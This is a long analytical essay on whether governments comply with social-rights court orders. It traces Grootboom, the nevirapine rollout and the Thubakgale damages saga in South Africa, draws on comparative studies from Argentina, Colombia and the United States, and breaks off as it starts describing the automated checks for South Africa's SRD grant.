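The less famous of the two *Grootboom* orders gave the claimants specific relief. When the Constitutional Court heard the appeal in May 2000, the province and the local municipality offered the families a marked-off site on the Wallacedene sports field, materials for waterproof shelters, and basic water, sanitation and refuse services. They made the offer "in the interests of humanity and pragmatism", without conceding that they had any constitutional duty to help, and the families accepted it.

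The authorities did not keep the agreement. Four months after the hearing the families went back to the Court, which turned the settlement into an order on 21 September 2000 and told the province and the municipality to report by 6 November. The province's lawyer wrote on that date that the province had complied. The municipality's lawyers sent a similar letter a week later.

In *Implementation of Grootboom*, the advocate Pillay described what she found when she inspected the site in October 2001. The community had received R200,000 for materials, and each household got a window, a door and metal sheets for a roof. The municipality had put up 20 toilets but was not maintaining them, and eight no longer worked. That left 12 working toilets for about 2,800 people, or more than 230 people each, and other Wallacedene residents used them too.

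The ten taps originally required a 25-cent token for every 25 litres, but the mechanism worked badly and somebody removed it, so water was free. Nobody collected the rubbish. The field had no drains, so rainwater pooled on the ground, and children who played in the water fell ill. The families used candles for light, and four serious fires had broken out since the order.

Pillay concluded that the authorities had carried out the interim order only "to a limited extent". Her account comes from one visit and from interviews with a community leader and officials, so it cannot show how conditions changed from month to month. But it shows how little the letters of November 2000 established, since a municipality can truthfully report that it has installed toilets and then let them break. A court that orders an agency to add a safeguard to its software would have the same reason to check again a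 year later.

The families did gain some security. Langford and Kahanovitz found that the parties seemed to have tacitly accepted that the community could stay on the field, despite complaints from sports clubs. The repeated evictions had ended, but the families had no legal title to the land and worried about losing it.

### A housing programme for emergencies

The final order contained no deadline and did not say which level of government had to act. Yacoob wrote in his reasons that the state must "devise, fund, implement and supervise" relief for people in desperate need. As Pillay points out, that sentence was not in the order, and officials can only be in contempt of an order. Somebody would have had to sue again to force the government to act.

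The province and the municipality disputed for months which of them was responsible. They settled the matter in June 2001, according to a letter from the South African Human Rights Commission to the Court. In January 2002 the national housing department told Pillay that it was still developing an emergency programme. By then only four of the nine provinces had adopted schemes to release land quickly, although the Court had used Cape Town's scheme as its example of a reasonable measure. Cape Town was no longer running that scheme in its original form because the government had reorganised the city's local councils.

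National and provincial ministers approved the emergency housing programme about two and a half years after the judgment, and it entered the National Housing Code in April 2004. It pays for help when people lose their shelter or face eviction or an immediate danger to life or health. The government soon added a programme to improve informal settlements in place.

The judgment deserves much of the credit for the emergency programme. The Court had identified a specific gap in national policy, and the new programme covered much of it. In a later case, *Nokotyana*, the Court treated the two additions to the code as implementing *Grootboom*. It is harder to accuse the government of disobeying the order by moving slowly, because the order set no timetable.

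Only municipalities can apply for money from the emergency programme, so a homeless family depends on officials who may not want to apply. Finding land and meeting the technical standards can also delay urgent help for a long time. Liebenberg has suggested that the programme may not fully satisfy the judgment, which also covered people living in "intolerable conditions". A family that has lived for years beside an open sewer may urgently need help even if officials don't recognise its situation as an emergency.

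Officials also set aside a fixed share of the government's budget, which the Court had not ordered. The housing department asked for at least 1 percent of the national housing budget. The Treasury wanted the provinces to hold the money, and legislation in 2001 let them use between 0.5 and 0.75 percent of their budgets for what Pillay calls "Grootboom-type situations". Langford and Kahanovitz give a figure of about 0.8 percent of the annual national housing budget. The department disliked dividing the money among the provinces because one might run out after floods while another had no emergencies and spent nothing.

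### The Human Rights Commission's monitoring

The Court had said in its reasons that the Human Rights Commission would monitor the state's efforts and report "if necessary". The order also left this out, and nobody knew whether the Commission was supposed to report to the judges or to Parliament.

The Commission visited Wallacedene several times, met local and provincial officials, and wrote to the Court on 14 November 2001. It warned that the local authority might have misunderstood the judgment. Officials were planning permanent housing for all of Wallacedene, but the Court had asked for quick, basic relief for people in crisis wherever they lived. The focus on Wallacedene, where the lawsuit began, gave its residents the kind of priority that the Court had tried to avoid.

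The Commission did much less about national policy. Its staff said they had sent the housing department many letters and received no reply. The Court did not publicly respond to the Commission's letter, and the Chief Justice later advised the Commission to send its reports to the legislature. Pillay thought a court should use such a body as a monitor only if the court keeps the case open, sets dates and orders the body to report back.

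### Wallacedene after 2001

The authorities eventually began to rebuild Wallacedene, but the work went slowly. They cancelled a builder's contract after allegations of corruption, and negotiated with residents over the quality and position of the houses and where people would live during construction. By 2010 some of the original claimants had moved into permanent homes.

The judgment may have delayed houses for the people who won the case. Geoff Budlender, who represented the community afterwards, told New Frame that the municipality used the ruling to argue that it had to serve those in greatest need, and that the families on the sports field were no longer among them because they had shelters and taps. He called this "a deeply ironic outcome" but admitted that the argument had some truth. The families went onto a waiting list for the fourth of ten building phases.

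Mawethu Sila, who had been a community leader with Irene Grootboom, said that he and most of the others in the case had state houses by 2011. This is one resident's recollection, not a count. Grootboom died before her house was built, and her relatives live in it. In 2020 Sila was watching new land occupations and evictions in Wallacedene.

Elsewhere in South Africa, the ruling made it harder for owners and cities to evict poor people into homelessness. Budlender said it had put a "brake on evictions" without stopping them. But temporary accommodation often becomes permanent because people cannot afford to leave it. Johannesburg put some of the people evicted from an abandoned factory in a shelter that locked them out every day. In 2017 the Constitutional Court struck down the shelter's rules, and the residents were still in temporary accommodation years later.

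### How far nevirapine spread

It was easier to tell whether the government had disobeyed the order in *Treatment Action Campaign*, because the order required it to lift its restriction on nevirapine "without delay". Gauteng, KwaZulu-Natal and the Western Cape announced plans to expand access before the final judgment, so that judgment cannot be the only cause of what happened there. The High Court's ruling and the campaign's pressure also preceded the final judgment.

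Other provinces needed more pressure. ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)* reports that follow-up included a contempt application against one provincial authority. The province was Mpumalanga, whose health minister, Sibongile Manana, had resisted antiretroviral drugs. According to Langford and Kahanovitz, TAC blamed a temporary failure to enforce the order on its own shift of attention to other issues.

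In 2008 Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that by 2005 about 30 percent of the pregnant women who needed preventive drugs were getting them. They compared this with their estimate of what the government could feasibly have achieved, and concluded that the slow programme had led to about 35,000 avoidable infections among babies between 2000 and 2005. That figure depends on how quickly they assumed a willing government could have moved. Even so, 30 percent was low three years after the order. The order dealt loosely with testing, though, and hospitals could not give the drug to women who did not know they had HIV, so the low coverage does not prove contempt of court.

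Several research groups have measured how many babies caught HIV from their mothers. Jackson and colleagues followed women at three of the original pilot sites: Paarl in the Western Cape, Umlazi in KwaZulu-Natal and Rietvlei, a poor rural area then in the Eastern Cape. Rollins and colleagues tested babies at vaccination clinics in KwaZulu-Natal, including some whose mothers had never joined the prevention programme. The South African Medical Research Council later ran national surveys at public clinics.

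| Period | Babies of HIV-positive mothers | Share with HIV |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Three pilot sites, about three weeks after birth | 8.6% in Paarl, 11.9% in Umlazi, 13.7% in Rietvlei |
| 2004–2005 | Vaccination clinics in KwaZulu-Natal, about six weeks | About 20% |
| 2010 | Public clinics nationwide, four to eight weeks | 3.5% |
| 2011 | Public clinics nationwide, four to eight weeks | 2.7% |
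| 2012–2013 | Public clinics nationwide, four to eight weeks | 2.6% |

These studies used different methods, so the figures do not form a single trend. The rate in Umlazi was much lower than the rate at the KwaZulu-Natal clinics, partly because the Umlazi researchers studied women the programme had already reached. The national surveys missed babies who never came to a clinic and those who later caught HIV from breast milk.

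The very low rates after 2010 owe more to new treatment policy than to the judgment. In the Ugandan trial that made single-dose nevirapine famous, about 12 percent of babies in the nevirapine group had HIV at six to eight weeks. Wider use of that regimen could hardly have brought the national rate down to 3 percent. In 2008 the government added a second drug, which women took during the last months of pregnancy. In 2010 it started treatment earlier, gave lifelong treatment to more women and gave breastfed babies daily nevirapine. The Court had allowed officials to adopt better methods, but it had not ordered these changes.

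ESCR-Net reports an estimate that the judgment saved tens of thousands of lives, but doesn't explain how it was calculated. A rough check suggests the number is possible. ESCR-Net also says nevirapine could have prevented 30,000 to 40,000 infections a year. If the drug reached 30 percent of the women who needed it in 2005, it would have prevented about 9,000 to 12,000 infections that year, and tens of thousands over several such years. But the judgment can be credited with all of these only if the government would have kept its restriction for years after winning the case. The government was already under heavy pressure, and some 5,000 people marched to the Court when the hearing opened. The ruling probably brought the drug to reluctant provinces sooner, though how much sooner is unknown.

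### Valhalla Park and Olivia Road

The city of Cape Town's failure to act on *Grootboom* came before a court in *City of Cape Town v Rudolph*. In 2002 the city tried to evict almost 50 people from shacks in a public park in Valhalla Park. It accused them of jumping the queue for housing, although many had been on the waiting list for more than a decade. The residents replied that the city still had no programme for people in crisis.

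Judge Selikowitz agreed with them. He thought another declaration would be too weak because the city had not acted on the one in *Grootboom*. He ordered the city to report on oath within four months on what it had done and what it would do next.

The city filed four reports. The residents were dissatisfied and went back to court, where Selikowitz found that the city now recognised what it had to do but still had no programme for their short-term needs. He declared again that the city was in breach, but ended his supervision. The reports had led the city to recognise the residents' rights and take some action, and he thought further supervision by a court would be inappropriate. He left the residents free to sue again.

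The city changed course afterwards. It developed a new housing policy, and nobody had to leave the park. In 2008 it budgeted for improvements there, and it later began building about 500 houses in the area, some of which it gave to residents from the case. City officials told Langford and Kahanovitz in February 2010 that the early lawsuits had helped them reform their policy, although they disliked detailed instructions from judges about its content or who should get a house. The officials had no obvious reason to praise a court that had ruled against them, though they may have had reasons to describe the past generously.

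The city had not complied when supervision ended, but houses were under construction six years later, so the result depends on when compliance is measured. The effect of the supervision is difficult to separate from the effects of the later declaration, the residents' own pressure and the new national money for emergencies.

Compliance came much faster in *Olivia Road*, where Johannesburg had negotiated the terms with the people it wanted to evict. Langford and Kahanovitz list it among the eviction cases in which authorities carried out settlements very quickly and often did more than they had promised. They leave the details to a paper by Stuart Wilson, a lawyer who had worked on the occupiers' side, which made him well placed to know what the city did but not a neutral observer. The speed is less surprising because the settlement covered a few hundred named people, while the declaration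 in *Grootboom* concerned a programme for the whole country.

Langford and Kahanovitz thought pressure from claimants and their supporters explained much of the difference between cases. The residents of Valhalla Park and Olivia Road were well organised, while the Grootboom community was more divided. But the two researchers warned against relying on this explanation alone. Prisoners at Westville, near Durban, had some of the strongest court orders in the country and the support of the Treatment Action Campaign in their fight for HIV treatment, but officials still resisted.

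### Three settlements in Ekurhuleni

Ekurhuleni, the large municipality east of Johannesburg, has been involved in several of the most disappointing cases. In *Nokotyana* (2009), residents of its Harry Gwala settlement wanted better toilets than pit latrines, and tall lights so that emergency vehicles could find their way at night. The provincial housing minister had gone three years without deciding their application to upgrade the settlement.

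The Constitutional Court criticised the delay and gave the minister another 14 months, but refused to order the toilets and lights. According to Langford and Kahanovitz, the minister only had to decide whether to upgrade the settlement. *Life after judgment* (2018), a study based on interviews with people involved in the case, instead describes the order as one to carry out the upgrade within 14 months. Refusing the upgrade on the last permitted day would have complied with the order on the first reading but not the second, and would have given the residents nothing new.

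The interview study describes implementation of the order as complex. Interviews are a good way to learn how officials and residents understood their duties and what obstacles they faced. They are less reliable for establishing exactly what the province did and when, which requires dated decisions and inspections of the settlement.

The residents of the Winnie Mandela settlement, also in Ekurhuleni, had a much more specific order. The state had approved housing subsidies for them, in some cases as early as 1998, and builders had used the money to put up houses, but other people moved in. The municipality admitted to a "dummy numbers" scheme that allocated the same plot to more than one person. Some of the rightful owners found out when they received bills for services at addresses where they had never lived. The residents were still living in shacks, with up to ten people in each.

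In December 2017 Judge Teffo ordered the municipality to give each resident a house by the end of 2018 and to register it in the resident's name a year later. The municipality had to report every three months, and a committee that included residents would oversee construction. On appeal, the municipality said it expected no delays, and the Supreme Court of Appeal moved the deadline for the houses to 30 June 2019. Two days before that deadline, the municipality asked for another year and for permission to provide flats instead of houses.

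Judge Basson refused because the deadline had passed by the time she heard the request. She also refused the residents' claim for R5,000 each for every month of further delay, roughly what they said it would cost to rent a decent home. Their appeal led to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's judgment in *Thubakgale and Others v Ekurhuleni Metropolitan Municipality and Others* (2021).

The judges dismissed the appeal by five votes to four. Justice Steven Majiedt, writing for the four in the minority, would have awarded each resident a token R10,000. He would also have ordered reports every three months and let the residents ask for more money after a year. He rejected monthly payments because they might discourage governments from starting housing schemes.

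The five judges who refused damages disagreed about why. Justice Chris Jafta, joined by two others, held that courts should never award damages to enforce social rights such as housing. In his view, the Constitution requires reasonable programmes and does not entitle a particular person to a house by a particular date. He added that taxpayers would pay the damages, not the officials at fault. Justice Mbuyiseli Madlanga, joined by one other, thought damages might be possible in another case but were not the most appropriate remedy in this one. Six of the nine judges therefore accepted that a court could sometimes award damages for a breach of social rights, although the official summary describes Jafta's judgment as the majority judgment.

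All five judges thought the residents should have asked the High Court to hold the municipality in contempt. The residents' lawyer had explained that it would be harder to prove that officials had disobeyed in bad faith. Jafta also asked why the residents, who had not wanted to make anyone else homeless, had not evicted the people in their houses.

The residents then followed the judges' advice. In the Pretoria High Court's *Thubakgale and Others v Ekurhuleni Metropolitan Municipality and Others* (2023), two of three judges found the municipality in contempt. The municipality admitted knowing of the order and not obeying it, so it had to show that it had not acted wilfully and in bad faith. It blamed unforeseen delays and a lack of money from the province. Judge Phahlane called these excuses because four annual budgets had passed and the municipality still had no firm date for the houses.

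She also noted that the Constitutional Court had decided the damages case on outdated information. The municipality had told the Court that it had offered the residents houses at Palm Ridge, which they had rejected as too far away. That offer was no longer open when the Court gave judgment. The residents said that the municipality had withdrawn it after they tried to accept.

In *Thubakgale*, according to Winchester (2023), the High Court gave the municipality until 15 December 2023 to provide the houses and said that the residents could claim damages if it did not. The dissenting judge, Kuny, thought the evidence did not meet the high standard for contempt. He pointed to vandalism at the building site in 2021, the Covid lockdown and the shortage of provincial funds. Winchester, who used to work at the institute that represented the residents, answers that the vandalism and the lockdown came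 well after the June 2019 deadline.

The court also fined the municipality R1,330,000, according to SECTION27's *MEC, Ekurhuleni v Thubakgale returns to the SCA*. That equals R10,000 for each of the 133 residents, the amount Majiedt had proposed. The residents had asked for the fine to go to the court's registrar, not to them. The municipality appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 26 February 2026, more than eight years after Teffo's order.

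This history suggests that the vagueness of the order was not the only reason *Grootboom* disappointed. Teffo had set a result and a deadline, required regular reports and given residents a place on the committee, but the municipality delivered no houses by the deadline or in the four years after it. The refusal of damages also made delay cheaper for the municipality. The residents could seek a contempt finding, as the five judges said, but they did not win one until August 2023, and the municipality could then appeal it.

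Some of the municipality's difficulties may have been real. *Judicial enforcement of the right to adequate housing against local government* (Mudau, 2025) argues that courts have given municipalities housing duties that they may lack the money or powers to perform. The paper draws on court decisions and legal research, not any one municipality's accounts, so it does not show that Ekurhuleni could not pay for 133 houses. The High Court answered that the municipality should have planned and budgeted for them as soon as it had a court order.

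The Ekurhuleni municipality has also undone the results of an earlier order. In 2011 the Constitutional Court required it to house about 800 families whom it had unlawfully evicted from Bapsfontein, and the N12 settlement in Benoni resulted from that ruling. In May 2026 demolition teams destroyed homes there while soldiers watched, in an operation against illegal miners, according to allAfrica's *Informal Settlement Destroyed By Operation Prosper Must Be Rebuilt, Court Rules* (2026). The High Court has since ordered the municipality to let the families return and give them new temporary homes.

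## Why some orders are obeyed and others are not

Ekurhuleni ignored a housing order that set a deadline and named the people who were to get houses, while Johannesburg quickly carried out a settlement with people it had wanted to evict. Researchers have offered at least six explanations for such differences: pressure from organised claimants, the clarity of the order, the cost to the defendant, continued supervision, officials' own support for the change, and the threat of penalties.

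The American political scientist Daniel Brinks combines most of these factors in one inequality, which Langford (2022) discusses in *The impact of public interest litigation*. A defendant obeys when it expects compliance to cost it less than defiance (Cc < Cd). The costs can be financial, political or "affective", which refers to how officials feel about obeying or defying a court.

Suppose a court orders a benefits agency to repay R20 million to people whose payments its software wrongly stopped. If the agency expects a one-in-four chance of a R10 million fine for refusing, the expected cost of refusing is R2.5 million, so on money alone it will ignore the order. If the minister also thinks she could lose her job over the scandal, the agency may decide to pay.

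The inequality is more useful as a checklist than as a test. Outsiders can rarely observe what officials think they would lose by complying with an order or defying it, and anyone who already knows that a government complied can conclude that its officials must have expected to lose more by defiance.

### The 2017 comparative study

*Social Rights Judgements and the Politics of Compliance* (Langford, Rodríguez-Garavito and Rossi, 2017) collects research on fourteen domestic and international jurisdictions. Escribano Carrascosa's (2018) review describes chapters on Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Costa Rica, India, South Africa and the United States. Other chapters cover the African human rights system, reproductive rights and Roma communities.

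The results ranged from striking successes to complete failures. They varied about as much as in earlier studies of civil rights judgments, which suggests that orders about housing or health are not uniquely hard to enforce. Langford and colleagues concluded that the defendants' political calculations and the form of the remedy affected the results most.

According to ESCR-Net, the book began with a meeting it organised in Bogotá, and some of the contributors came from organisations that bring these lawsuits. Julieta Rossi, one of the editors, studied compliance in thirteen Argentine cases with Martín Sigal and Diego Morales. Their detailed account appears in *Derechos Sociales y Procesos Colectivos*, by Delamata, Rodríguez Garavito and colleagues.

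The three researchers asked whether people who had won in court were living under different conditions afterwards. They used court files, interviews and their own experience, since each had been involved in some of the cases, either as a lawyer or through an organisation that led the litigation. They graded compliance by degree because officials had often done something, but not enough. They accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether a government had complied.

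Their involvement gave them details that an outsider would have missed, but they were partly assessing the results of their own side's lawsuits. When a court relies on the defendant's reports, the bias is likely to favor the defendant instead. They also chose cases that were novel or exemplary and left out claims by individuals, which they thought courts could usually enforce easily. Like Langford and Kahanovitz's South African cases, these are not a representative sample.

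Eleven of the thirteen cases concerned a fairly well-defined group or place, such as four blocks of a Buenos Aires settlement that had no drinking water. All but one of these eleven orders led to some progress. The other two cases were much larger. In one, Argentina's Supreme Court ordered a clean-up of the Matanza-Riachuelo river basin in 2008. The pollution affected at least three million people, and the defendants included the national government, the province and city of Buenos Aires, 14 municipalities and 44 companies.

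Seven years later, workers had removed 170,000 tonnes of waste from the riverbanks, and inspectors were checking more factories. But the authorities, who had agreed in 2010 to find housing solutions for 17,771 families, had no single list of the settlements that needed help. The body that monitored the clean-up said the results were no longer satisfactory, and a judge ordered a new plan.

The size of the problem therefore seems to matter, but thirteen cases are too few to isolate its effect, because six factors, each simply present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. Delamata and colleagues acknowledge that the factors interact, so a passive judge may still get results if the claimants are strong and the officials are willing.

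### Organised claimants

In Villa La Dulce, also in Buenos Aires, 86 families lived on a street for 11 months after an eviction. The city broke its promise to give them homes within 60 days, so they sued and reached a second agreement, which the court approved. The city eventually built the homes. Delamata and colleagues give much of the credit to an alliance of the families, a human rights organisation, the Catholic Church's social ministry and public bodies such as the city's ombudsman. Each could put pressure on different officials.

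Claimants also gave courts information that was hard to get elsewhere. In a case about school buses for children in two settlements, the mothers attended hearings and helped the judge and officials decide which arrangements would work. When a service's users are in court, it is also harder for an official to tell the judge that the service is running if it is not.

But organised claimants can win in court and still get very little. In 2014 a mine in northern Mexico spilled about 40 million litres of acidified copper sulphate into two rivers. Residents formed river committees, and more than a dozen lawsuits followed. In 2020 the Supreme Court told the company and the authorities to explain their clean-up measures and let the communities propose others. ESCR-Net's *Submission to the call for inputs on legal enforcement of ESC rights* (2026) reports that only six of 37 planned water treatment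 plants exist, and none reliably removes heavy metals. The submission is an advocacy document by groups that work on the cases it describes, but its count of treatment plants is fairly easy to check.

The effect of organisation is hard to measure because claimants without it seldom reach a final judgment. Langford notes that many countries provide no legal aid for such claims, so poor claimants depend on voluntary lawyers and well-resourced organisations. A study of court victories will therefore include few unsupported claimants to compare with the organised ones.

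### Clear orders

A clear order can make noncompliance harder to excuse. Buenos Aires had been teaching some children from poor settlements in container classrooms. According to Delamata and colleagues, once a court identified the practice as discriminatory, the city had a simple way to end it and could not comfortably defend it in public.

The one complete failure among the eleven smaller Argentine cases also involved a clear order. A court gave a railway company 60 days to make the stations on a commuter line accessible to people with disabilities, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 2000. Construction began only in 2014, after the state had taken over the trains for other reasons.

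Figures from international courts seem to support the case for clarity, since governments pay compensation more often than they carry out reforms. Rodríguez Garavito and Kauffman (2014), in *Guía para implementar decisiones sobre derechos sociales*, report that European states comply with about 82 percent of the European Court of Human Rights' orders to pay money, but only 31 to 41 percent of its more complex orders. They also give figures from a 2012 study of the Inter-American human rights system:

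| What the state had to do | Share of orders obeyed |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge responsibility symbolically | 64% |
| Pay compensation | 60% |
| Train public officials | 38% |
| Change laws or administrative rules | 19% |
| Set up community development funds or projects | 11% |
| Provide scholarships or other educational benefits | 8% |
| Provide physical or mental health care | 0% |

However, orders to provide scholarships or treat a particular victim are not especially vague. They require an agency to organise something and keep paying for it, while compensation requires one payment. The differences in the table may therefore reflect effort more than clarity. The figures also depend on how researchers count compliance. A 2010 study of the same system, which counted partial payment, found compliance with 92 percent of compensation orders and 46 percent of orders to change legislation.

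New York's public housing shows how much the wording of a numerical target matters. In *Baez*, tenants with asthma sued the New York City Housing Authority in 2013 over persistent mould. A consent decree approved the next year required the authority to finish simple repairs in an average of seven days and complex ones in an average of 15. The authority could meet these targets even if some tenants waited much longer. If nine simple repairs took two days each and a tenth took 50, the average would be 6.8 days.

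The housing authority failed to comply, and in December 2015 Judge William Pauley appointed a special master. The parties negotiated a revised decree, approved in 2018, which required the authority to meet the seven- and 15-day limits in 95 percent of cases. The example above would miss that target, because only 90 percent of the repairs were on time. The revised decree also added an independent data analyst, an independent mould expert and an ombudsperson to handle tenants' complaints.

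The authority got better at inspecting complaints, but for years it remained far from the repair targets, partly because it lacked plasterers, carpenters and other skilled workers. The precise deadlines and better data made the failure easy to see but did not fix the shortage. They also changed what the authority could report without being challenged. A landlord can close a work order on time without fixing the leak that caused the mould, just as a benefits agency can close a complaint about its software without correcting the error.

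Even an order that describes the result precisely may leave open who has to achieve it. In December 2023 a Peruvian court ordered the clean-up of Huancavelica, a city contaminated by mercury mining that began in the colonial period. The mining ministry answered that a mine's operator had to identify contaminated sites, although the mines had closed in the 1970s and no operator remained. The ministry asked the court to declare the judgment unenforceable. The court refused, but ESCR-Net reports that the state has made no meaningful progress on a clean-up plan. Government tests in 2024 found illegal levels of toxic metals at 23 of 25 residential sites.

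### What compliance costs

Two defendants in a Chicago housing case faced very different political consequences. In 1966 Dorothy Gautreaux and other Black tenants sued the Chicago Housing Authority for putting public housing almost entirely in Black neighbourhoods. A federal judge ruled for them in 1969 and ordered the authority to build its next 700 homes in mainly white areas, along with at least three-quarters of the homes it built after that.

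White residents strongly opposed this, and the city council, whose approval the authority needed, would not approve enough sites. The authority largely stopped building and completed little more than 100 new homes in the following decade. In 1987 a judge transferred the programme to a private developer as receiver, which completed well over a thousand.

The claimants had also sued the federal housing department. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a remedy could extend to the suburbs, the department began helping Black families rent private apartments across the region. A consent decree in 1981 required the programme to continue until it had placed 7,100 families, which it did in 1998. More than half of the families moved to suburbs. They moved in small numbers to existing buildings, so opponents had no construction project to fight.

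The contrast supports Brinks's explanation, since the same lawsuit led to years of obstruction where compliance threatened local politicians, while the target was met where it did not. But renting apartments is easier than building them, and the two agencies answered to different voters, so the case does not show how much of the difference came from the threat to politicians. The receiver's record suggests that a court can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the work to someone who does not need to win elections.

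The cost of obeying a court order may matter less than politicians claim. In March 2026 an Argentine appeals court upheld an order that the government restore university salaries and scholarships, as a law required. The judges cited an official estimate that this would cost 0.23 percent of national income. According to ESCR-Net, the government still had not complied by the end of April and said that its policy of having no budget deficit came first. The sum was small, but the president had built his reputation on cutting public spending. Governments can also lose support by helping unpopular people. In the Roma cases in the 2017 book, as Escribano Carrascosa describes them, public attitudes towards the claimants affected whether officials carried out judgments.

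American lawsuits over school funding provide better evidence on spending because researchers can compare states where the claimants won with states where they didn't. Langford describes a 2007 study by Christopher Berry of all the states from 1970 to 2003. A successful judgment added roughly $450 per pupil in state revenue, about 14 percent of the average. Inequality in funding between districts fell by about 16 percent. Teaching improved less consistently, though Kentucky made large gains. Legislators could comply with a funding order by changing a formula, but better teaching required thousands of people to do their jobs differently.

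### Continued supervision

Colombia's Constitutional Court has supervised compliance with its 2004 ruling T-025 for many years. By the time of the ruling, the country's armed conflict had driven well over a million people from their homes. The Court combined 108 complaints from 1,150 families and declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", its term for a widespread violation of rights caused by the failures of many public bodies. It told the government to work out what its displacement policy would cost, find the money and guarantee a minimum of protection, but left the details of the policy to officials.

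The judges kept the case open and held more than a dozen public hearings in the first several years. Ministers had to explain their progress in front of displaced people, human rights organisations and UN agencies. The Court also adopted indicators of whether people could exercise their rights, because early government reports described activities and budgets but not their effects.

César Rodríguez-Garavito, one of the editors of the 2017 book, studied the results in *Beyond the Courtroom* (2011). The displacement budget had grown several times over, and agencies that had barely communicated were beginning to coordinate. The press and the public had come to see displacement more as a violation of rights. Access to schools and health care was fairly good, at around 80 percent, but surveys found that only about one displaced household in 20 had adequate housing and nearly all were poor. In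 2009 the Court held that the unconstitutional state of affairs continued.

It was easier for supervision to make officials write plans and report on them than to create jobs or houses. The conflict was also displacing new people every year. Rodríguez-Garavito compared T-025 with a 1998 ruling in which the same Court condemned prison overcrowding but left the follow-up to other bodies. The prison ruling achieved much less, and in 2013 the Court declared another unconstitutional state of affairs in the prisons. He concluded that judges get the best results by defining rights strongly, leaving officials some choice of method and monitoring them closely.

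The comparison is useful because the same court made both rulings. But displaced people had international support and more public sympathy than prisoners, and the Court may have supervised their case because it thought supervision could succeed. Nobody knows what the government would have spent on displaced people if the hearings had stopped in 2005.

Sean Reardon and three colleagues came closer to answering that kind of question in *Brown Fades* (2012), a study of American school desegregation. In the early 1990s the Supreme Court made it easier for judges to release school districts from desegregation orders. More than 200 of about 480 medium-sized and large districts left court supervision at different times between 1991 and 2009. The researchers measured how unevenly Black and white pupils were spread among the schools in each district, and compared the trend after release with the trend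 in districts still under orders.

Segregation rose gradually in the released districts relative to the others, and the difference was still growing about ten years later. The increase was larger in the South, in primary schools and in districts that had been relatively well integrated before release. The economist Byron Lutz had found a similar pattern a year earlier and called the increase moderate.

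This design is better than a study of famous judgments because it covers hundreds of districts, includes a comparison group and uses enrolment figures instead of a defendant's description of its own efforts. But judges did not release districts at random. If they released those where segregation was about to rise anyway, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of release.

Release also ends both the judge's monitoring and the district's duty to follow the plan. A district that returns to neighbourhood schools after its release is not disobeying an order. The study shows that the changes often fade when a court withdraws, but it therefore cannot show whether regular reports to a judge would have achieved as much as the order itself.

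David Liebowitz, in *Ending to What End?* (2018), found that release from court supervision raised the share of 16- to 19-year-olds who had dropped out of school by about one percentage point among Black teenagers and about three among Hispanic teenagers. Residential segregation between Hispanic and white people also rose moderately in the short term. In 2024 Reardon and Ann Owens linked the growth of segregation in large districts since 2000 to the end of court supervision and the spread of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run.

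### Officials who want the change

As Alito noted in *Horne*, officials sometimes welcome an order because it helps them get money. It can also help them overcome a reluctant colleague. Delamata and colleagues add that politicians are more willing to act when they can finish within their own term and take the credit. A plan to clean a river over several decades gives them little such incentive, because the early costs fall during their term but the parks won't open until their successors are in office.

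Support from officials makes compliance more likely, but it also makes the court's contribution harder to prove. Rodríguez Garavito and Kauffman describe a 2007 study of decisions by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. In seven cases, all about Rwanda or Nigeria, the state did what the commission had recommended only after the government changed. The researchers put these cases in a separate category instead of counting them as successes, because the new governments had not acted in order to comply.

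The date of the assessment can have a similar effect. Langford found that 90 percent of the Grootboom community had permanent housing by 2012, while many scholars who called the case a failure relied on a newspaper article from 2005. A later assessment gives slow officials time to comply, but elections, budgets and new policies in the meantime could also explain the result.

### Fines and prison

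Penalties work fairly well when a defendant can comply quickly. Paola Bergallo examined 60 Argentine lawsuits about health care, mostly claims by individuals for treatment. In 15 of the lawsuits, the judge had to fine the defendant before it complied, and the claimants then reported receiving what the court ordered. Langford writes that India's Supreme Court had some success when it threatened to imprison officials who did not convert vehicles to cleaner fuel.

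In the larger Argentine cases, fines did little to enforce whole judgments. The judge in the railway case imposed fines and even filed a criminal complaint, but the company built no ramps. Fines worked better when judges attached them to one step, such as handing over information or finishing a building. Delamata and colleagues cite Villa La Dulce as an example. An official can avoid a fine by producing a missing document by Friday, but she can't rebuild a railway line in that time, so the fine only adds an expense that taxpayers may end up paying.

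A court can also discourage defiance by changing what happens if the defendant does nothing. In 1973 New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the state's system of school funding was unconstitutional and gave the legislature time to replace it. After years of delay, the court forbade the state to spend money on schools under the old system from July 1976. The schools closed for about a week that summer, and the legislature passed the state's first broad income tax to pay for a new system. This threat was far more powerful than a fine, but it depended on the court's willingness to hurt pupils if the legislature still did not act.

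Money from Congress may have done more than judges to desegregate Southern schools. Gerald Rosenberg, in *The Hollow Hope* (1991), pointed out that very little changed in the ten years after *Brown*. Congress then barred discrimination in federally funded programmes in 1964 and greatly increased school spending in 1965, so a district that stayed segregated could lose a large grant. By the 1972–73 school year, about 91 percent of Black children in the South attended school with at least some white pupils. But the Supreme Court had also begun to demand results instead of promises in 1968, and officials needed the courts' definition of desegregation to decide which districts should lose their grants.

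## Automated decisions by public bodies

In January 2025 a South African judge applied the reasonableness test to an automated decision system. The system determines each month who gets the Social Relief of Distress grant, a R370 payment for adults with almost no money. The judge held that much of the system was unconstitutional. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

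The government introduced the grant in May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, for unemployed people aged 18 to 59. It paid R350 a month, with no income test. In April 2022 the minister of social development moved the grant under the ordinary welfare statute, cut the income limit from R595 a month to R350 and made people apply online. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, recorded that between March and April 2022 applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Nobody disputed that the stricter rules caused the drop. The Black Sash Trust sued, and a settlement raised the limit to R624, then the official food poverty line.

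The Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and #PayTheGrants, a welfare rights campaign, brought the larger case in July 2023. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, by their lawyers at the Socio-Economic Rights Institute, lists nine reasons why eligible people went without the grant. Some concern the software and the data, and others concern the size of the grant and the budget.

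### How the checks work

Under the rules that Twala examined, the South African Social Security Agency handled an application in these steps:

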